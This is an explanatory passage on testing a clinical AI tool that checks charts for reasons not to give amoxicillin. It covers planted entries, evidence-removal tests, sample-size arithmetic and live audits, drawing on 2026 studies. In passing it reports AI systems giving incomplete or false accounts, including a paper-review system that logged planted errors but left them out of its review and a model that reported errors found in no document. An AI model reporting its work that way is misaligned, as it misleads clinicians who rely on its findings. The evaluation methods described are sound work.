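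A second model adds little if both models read the same truncated file. Two models that receive only the last two years of the penicillin chart will both miss the 2022 test, whoever developed them. To catch that kind of miss, the second model needs access to the original record and a different way of searching it.

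## How to test a system that must read the whole record

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that reads a patient's chart and checks whether anything in it rules out amoxicillin. The tool can certify that nothing does, refuse and cite the entry that rules the drug out, or report that it can't decide because something is missing. Before relying on the certificates, the hospital needs to know how often they are wrong. Published benchmarks don't measure this, because they use other records and mostly other tasks, but the hospital can run its own test in six steps.

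### Step 1: Define the failures and their severity

The worst failure is a false certificate, where the tool certifies a chart that records a severe reaction to a penicillin. A false refusal usually does less harm to each patient, but it can affect many more of them. The tool can also refuse for the wrong reason, such as citing a childhood stomach upset but missing a later anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction). A refusal should therefore count as correct only if the tool cites the decisive entry.

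Graders need written rules for rating severity, because they disagree without them. Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading missing facts in clinical notes without rules had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a written rubric, although they also graded a different set of facts. The hospital should write its rules before the test, so that nobody can reclassify an embarrassing miss as trivial afterwards.

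### Step 2: Build the answer key from the chart and audit it

Two clinicians independently read each chart in full and list every entry that bears on amoxicillin, with its page and date. A third settles their disagreements. The clinicians have to work from the original documents because allergy lists and summaries can contain errors, as the audit of clinicians' reference notes showed.

An answer key can be mostly right and still be too inaccurate for this purpose. Cahoon and colleagues had 15 physicians check 675 questions and answers that a model had generated from patient notes, with two physicians per question. The physicians judged 92.0% of the answers consistent with the chart and 89.8% complete, and the researchers kept only 508 of the questions. If a tenth of the answers in a key are incomplete, a tester can't use it to tell whether a tool misses 1% of entries. Planting entries mostly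 avoids this problem, because the tester knows where they are. The supposedly clean charts still need the audit, because a real allergy that nobody noticed would make a correct refusal look like a false alarm.

A question may also have several right answers, depending on how it is interpreted. In a sample of 100 questions, Cahoon and colleagues found at least one other valid interpretation for 87. Recall rose by 0.12 when they scored each response against the interpretation that fit it best. For the amoxicillin tool, the hospital has to decide whether "rules out" means any recorded penicillin allergy or only a severe one.

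If a model does the marking, the tester should keep that model and its instructions fixed. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, studied a system that answers questions from databases. When they rebuilt their automatic marker and re-marked the same answers, the share it accepted rose from 72.9% to 82.6%.

### Step 3: Plant entries in real charts

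The tester then adds invented entries to copies of the audited charts. All the examples below concern penicillins, including ampicillin, a close relative of amoxicillin.

| Planted entry | Example | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A 2016 letter from another hospital describes anaphylaxis after ampicillin | Refuse, citing the letter |
| Contradiction | The same letter, in a chart whose newest note reads "no known drug allergies" | Refuse, citing both |
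| Superseded allergy | A 2019 allergy entry, and a 2022 clinic letter that removes it after a supervised test | Certify |
| Superseded all-clear | The same 2022 letter, and a severe reaction in 2024 | Refuse, citing the 2024 reaction |

The two superseded cases belong together. A tool that always trusts the newest entry passes both, so the tester should add a version in which the newest entry is only a copy of the old allergy entry.

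Every altered chart needs a control copy. The control should include a harmless letter of the same length and format as the one added to the altered chart, such as a letter about a sprained ankle. Otherwise the tool could succeed merely by detecting that one copy has an extra letter.

Each copy of the amoxicillin charts should have only one decisive planted entry, because a tool that finds the first of several can refuse without reading the rest. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also limited the number of errors per copy. It used one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with at most four errors each, because real papers rarely contain a dozen.

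Poorly made planted errors are too easy to spot. The checks in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reject planted errors that look like typos and statements that are unsupported but not provably wrong. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 75% of absurd insertions but only 50% of statements whose meaning the testers had reversed. A planted record of anaphylaxis should therefore read like a real one, and the rest of the chart should fit it. If the reaction happened in this hospital, the chart would normally also contain an emergency visit and an order for adrenaline, but if it happened elsewhere, a single scanned letter may be the only evidence.

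### Step 4: Change one condition at a time

The same planted letter can be easy to find in one chart and hard to find in another. To learn why, the tester keeps the letter and changes one condition:

- **Length:** add or remove notes that have nothing to do with allergies.
- **Position:** move the letter within the input but keep its date.
- **Age:** change its date but keep its position.
- **Similar distractors:** add entries such as the mother's penicillin allergy or a rash after ibuprofen.

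A test should report results by the age of the needed facts, separately from their position, because a single average over all the questions would hide a drop in recall for older facts. Cahoon and colleagues found such a drop when the oldest fact needed was more than 180,000 tokens back. Recall fell by 0.16 for models that received as many recent notes as their context windows could hold and by 0.25 for models limited to the last 180,000 tokens, but it did not fall significantly with the search-based methods.

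Copied text can also be a distractor. *Temporal Evidence Allocation For Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval* (2026) describes an invented chart in which six follow-up notes repeat the same cancer diagnosis. A search limited to a few passages may select mostly repeats and leave out isolated reports. Six copies of "no known drug allergies" could cause a search to miss the ampicillin letter in the same way.

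The tester should also use as many documents per request as the hospital will in practice. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50% of the planted errors when given one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large ones. With the large batches, it also reported errors found in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel".

Four conditions with four settings each give 256 combinations to test. Changing one condition at a time from a common starting point requires only 13, but this misses conditions that are harmful mainly in combination, such as distractors in a long input. A final round should therefore combine the worst realistic settings.

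### Step 5: Remove the decisive page

The tester takes a chart that the tool correctly refused to certify, removes the ampicillin letter and runs the tool again. The tool should now certify the chart. The tester also takes a chart that the tool certified because a 2022 test had disproved an old allergy. If the tester removes the clinic's letter reporting that test, the tool should no longer certify the chart.

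Models often give the same answer with or without the evidence for it. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted either a sentence that supported the answer or an equally long sentence that did not. In their development data, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63% to 78% of cases. Another dataset includes versions of its texts that are labeled unanswerable. On those versions, the models repeated about a fifth of their correct answers, even though the text needed to support them was missing. These were small open models answering general questions, so they may have known some answers already. Similarly, most patients can take amoxicillin, so a medical tool that approved it for everyone without reading their charts would usually be right.

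Two controls make it easier to interpret the result of removing the decisive page. First, the tester removes an irrelevant page of the same length instead. If the conclusion still changes, the tool is unstable, and the change after removing the decisive page proves little. Second, the tester rewords the decisive page without changing its meaning, which should leave the conclusion the same. An agent in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) passed this kind of test in 92% of cases. If removing the decisive page doesn't change the conclusion, the tester must check whether another page contains the same fact before counting a failure.

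Lei and Liu also offer a more sensitive check for hospitals that run their own models. It compares the scores the model gives to every possible next word before and after a deletion. When the answer stayed the same, this comparison identified which of two deletions had removed evidence 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Step 6: Ask what the chart cannot answer

Some charts can't support any certificate. A tester can create such a chart by adding a note from 2018 that reads "severe reaction to antibiotic, see attached letter" and leaving out the letter. The tool should report that it cannot decide and point to the missing letter. Near misses like this are a better test than an empty chart, and Akinrele and colleagues used questions built on the same principle.

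A system can mistake a partial list for a complete one. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a case in which three agents had to determine whether the actor Glen Powell hosted an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. They received ten sources that listed hosts, none of which mentioned Powell, and all three answered no. Powell had hosted an episode, but the search had not retrieved an article about it, so further discussion among the agents could not have helped. A medical chart that lists several drug reactions may seem complete in the same way.

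The tester should also count how often the tool declines to decide about complete charts, because a tool that always declines would pass this step.

### Three runs to find the point of loss

When the tool wrongly certifies a chart, the tester asks the underlying model the same question with three inputs: the whole record, the passages the system selected, and only the correct passages from the answer key.

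| Whole record | System's selection | Correct passages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model weighs the evidence badly or lacks medical knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The search left out the letter or something needed to understand it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | If the selection includes the letter, the model overlooked it among other text; if not, the search lost it, and reading everything would not have helped |
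| Right or wrong | Right | Right | A later step dropped the finding, or the output varies from run to run |

Each input needs several runs, since one lucky answer can suggest the wrong explanation. A run on the whole chart is impossible if the chart exceeds the model's context window.

In *ObGynLongBench*, Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with 1,500 multiple-choice questions about 976 real pregnancies. All 17 models scored 7.6 to 22.7 percentage points lower with the full history than with only the relevant evidence. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong 31.3% of the time with the full history and 20.9% of the time with only the evidence, so perfect selection of the evidence would have reduced its errors by only about a third. In contrast, the system in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*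 (2026) answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly once it had the right evidence, so better search was the priority there.

A model can fail a task even when it has the right passages. In *QO-Bench* (2026), a model failed 570 of 735 questions that required a list, although it had all the right articles. When it had to find the overlap between two lists, it returned nothing for 83 of 91 questions, even though it was good at compiling each list separately. If a tool compared a patient's medicines with a list of drugs that interact with amoxicillin, an empty result like this would look as if there were no interactions.

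The tester should run the comparison on some correct answers too, because a system can be right without having complete evidence. *FinRCA-Bench* (2026) sorts 437 attempts at finding the causes of problems in financial data. Of the wrong answers, 95 lacked necessary evidence and 15 had enough. But 254 of the 318 correct answers also lacked complete evidence.

Testers have to change the method for false refusals, because a clean chart contains no decisive passage to supply. They can instead give the model the entry it cited, together with the surrounding notes. If the model then certifies the chart, it probably took the entry out of context the first time.

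### What a log of opened pages proves

If a complete log shows that the tool never opened a page, the tool has no basis for certifying the whole chart. The log has to record the text that reached the model, not just file names, because a system can open a 40-page letter and pass on only the beginning, as the script for veterans' contracts did.

A log with every page in it proves much less, because the model may have received the ampicillin letter and ignored it, or noticed the reaction and left it out of its report. In *ProReviewer* (2026), for example, a system for reviewing scientific papers logged some planted errors but omitted them from the final review. A hospital can use the log to reject a certificate, but needs the removal test in step 5 to see whether a page influenced the conclusion.

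### How many planted entries are enough

Suppose the tool misses a share m of decisive entries, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability that it finds all n planted entries is

(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this gives the rule of thumb that lawyers use for elusion samples:

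m ≈ 3 / n

A tool that finds all of 100 planted entries may still miss about 3% of entries. To show with 95% confidence that recall exceeds 99%, the tool must find all of 299 planted entries, because a tool with 99% recall would do that just under 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). If the hospital allows one miss, it needs 473 entries.

A good tool can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of finding all 299 entries. The hospital should set the number of entries and permitted misses in advance. Repeating the test until the tool passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

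The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but misses in the same chart tend to cluster. Xiang and colleagues' test included two questions about each of 240 patients. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 61.4% of the second questions right when it had answered the first correctly and 48.8% when it had not. For Gemini 3 Flash the difference was less than one point, so the amount of clustering varies by model.

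Suppose the hospital plants ten entries in each of 30 charts and the tool finds all 300. If the entries were independent, the upper bound would be 1%. If the tool always finds or misses a chart's entries together, the test has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%. A common approximation for the cases in between is

effective number of entries = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of entries per chart and ρ is the correlation between them. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the 300 entries are worth about 107, and the bound is 2.8%. A test without misses can't reveal ρ, so the safest design uses one planted entry in each of 299 different charts. Several altered copies of one chart still count as one chart.

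If the system misses anything, the tester can estimate the uncertainty in its miss rate by repeatedly drawing whole charts at random and recalculating the rate. Venkat and Anjali did this with whole databases, and Fox and colleagues with whole consultations. The method doesn't work for a perfect score, because every new draw also contains no misses.

### Why recall needs a false-alarm rate

Recall can mislead unless the tester also reports the results on the clean twins, as the judges of agents' logs showed. Venkat and Anjali's study is another example. They planted a wrong calculation in each answer, such as a sum in place of an average, and their system withheld 75% of the altered answers. But it had withheld 38% of the same answers before they planted anything. Of the 37 answers it had originally shown, it withheld 26 (70%) once they contained the error.

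The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% (the upper limit of a two-sided interval). If 5% of runs contained a fault, all of the judge's flags would be correct at the observed rate of zero, but only 55% would be correct at a rate of 3.6%.

### Planted and natural errors

Finding 299 planted entries shows high recall only for similar entries. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that review scientific papers, using both contradictions planted by a language model and real errors that had led authors to withdraw their papers. The table compares the paper's best system with two others tested on both kinds of error.

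| Study | What the system checks | Planted errors caught | Natural errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues | Scientific papers | Over 70% of the gravest | 16% to 26% |
| Venkat and Anjali | Answers from databases | 70% to 100%, depending on the type | 43.7% |
| Mohammadi | Logs of AI agents | 44 of 50 early stops | 6 of 13 early stops |

All three comparisons have flaws. Teo and colleagues planted contradictions in papers on AI, while the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics. The stated reasons for withdrawal were sometimes vague, so it was hard to tell whether a review had found the same error. Mohammadi's natural sample is tiny. Venkat and Anjali's 43.7% may make the system look better than it is, since it also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers. Still, all three gaps are in the same direction, and it would be unwise to assume that a medical tool is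 an exception.

Awkward wording is one possible cause. People who rated 50 of Teo and colleagues' planted contradictions found that 34% did not fit the surrounding text, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. Testers can also plant only the errors they think of. Venkat and Anjali give the example of a query that counts the sites in one state and returns 2 instead of 213, because staff had stopped filling in the location column years earlier. A tester who didn't know this would not think to plant that error.

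A hospital can supplement the planted entries with its own past mistakes. It could take the charts of patients who had a reaction after being prescribed a penicillin despite an earlier warning, cut each chart off the day before the prescription, and see whether the tool finds the warning. There will be few such charts, so the hospital should report their results separately instead of averaging them with the results from hundreds of planted entries.

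### Keeping the results valid

A public benchmark loses value once its questions and answers enter the training data of new models. Cahoon and colleagues designed theirs so that they can regenerate it from new patients. On 1,000 questions from 2026 admissions, Qwen 3.5 27B had a recall of 0.70, compared with 0.73 on the original set, so the new questions were about as hard. As with the second collection of Treasury accounts, new material helps separate general skill from familiarity. A hospital can keep its test charts private, but if its engineers use them to improve the tool's instructions, the hospital needs new charts for the final test.

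Test results also go out of date when the model, the surrounding software or the format of the records changes. Updating the software that ran Mohammadi's judge was enough to change the judge's detection rates. For tasks that run automatically, Stanford keeps a set of patient records with answers from clinicians. Shah and colleagues report that staff rerun this set whenever a model is updated or withdrawn. Staff also periodically extract some of these patients' records again and compare them with the original versions. This comparison can catch problems unrelated to the model, such as a new export format that drops scanned letters.

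The hospital should store the test software, instructions and model version along with the charts. Venkat and Anjali had to rebuild their test software because they could not recover it less than two weeks after the first run.

### Sampling live cases

Once the tool is in use, the hospital can check real certificates. Live cases contain natural errors and reflect the charts that staff submit, but they are an inefficient way to measure misses. If 2% of charts contained an entry that rules out amoxicillin and the tool missed 5% of these, about one certificate in 1,000 would be false. Clinicians who read 500 certified charts in full would have a 60% chance of finding no false certificate. To see 299 natural decisive entries, they would have to read about 15,000 charts.

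User feedback is easier to collect, but it covers only the cases a system flags. One of Stanford's automatic tools suggests patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and 81% of clinicians' responses to it were positive. That figure doesn't measure how many suitable patients the tool missed. To find out, someone has to check patients it didn't suggest, as elusion sampling in lawsuits checks documents the software marked irrelevant.

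The hospital can find more missed entries in live checks by choosing some charts deliberately, such as those of certified patients who later needed adrenaline. This sample can't provide an overall miss rate, because it is drawn from cases where something may have gone wrong, but it can reveal kinds of entries that nobody thought to plant. Stanford adds clinicians' verdicts from daily use to its test sets. A hospital could likewise add every missed entry to its own, so that the next version of the tool is tested on it.
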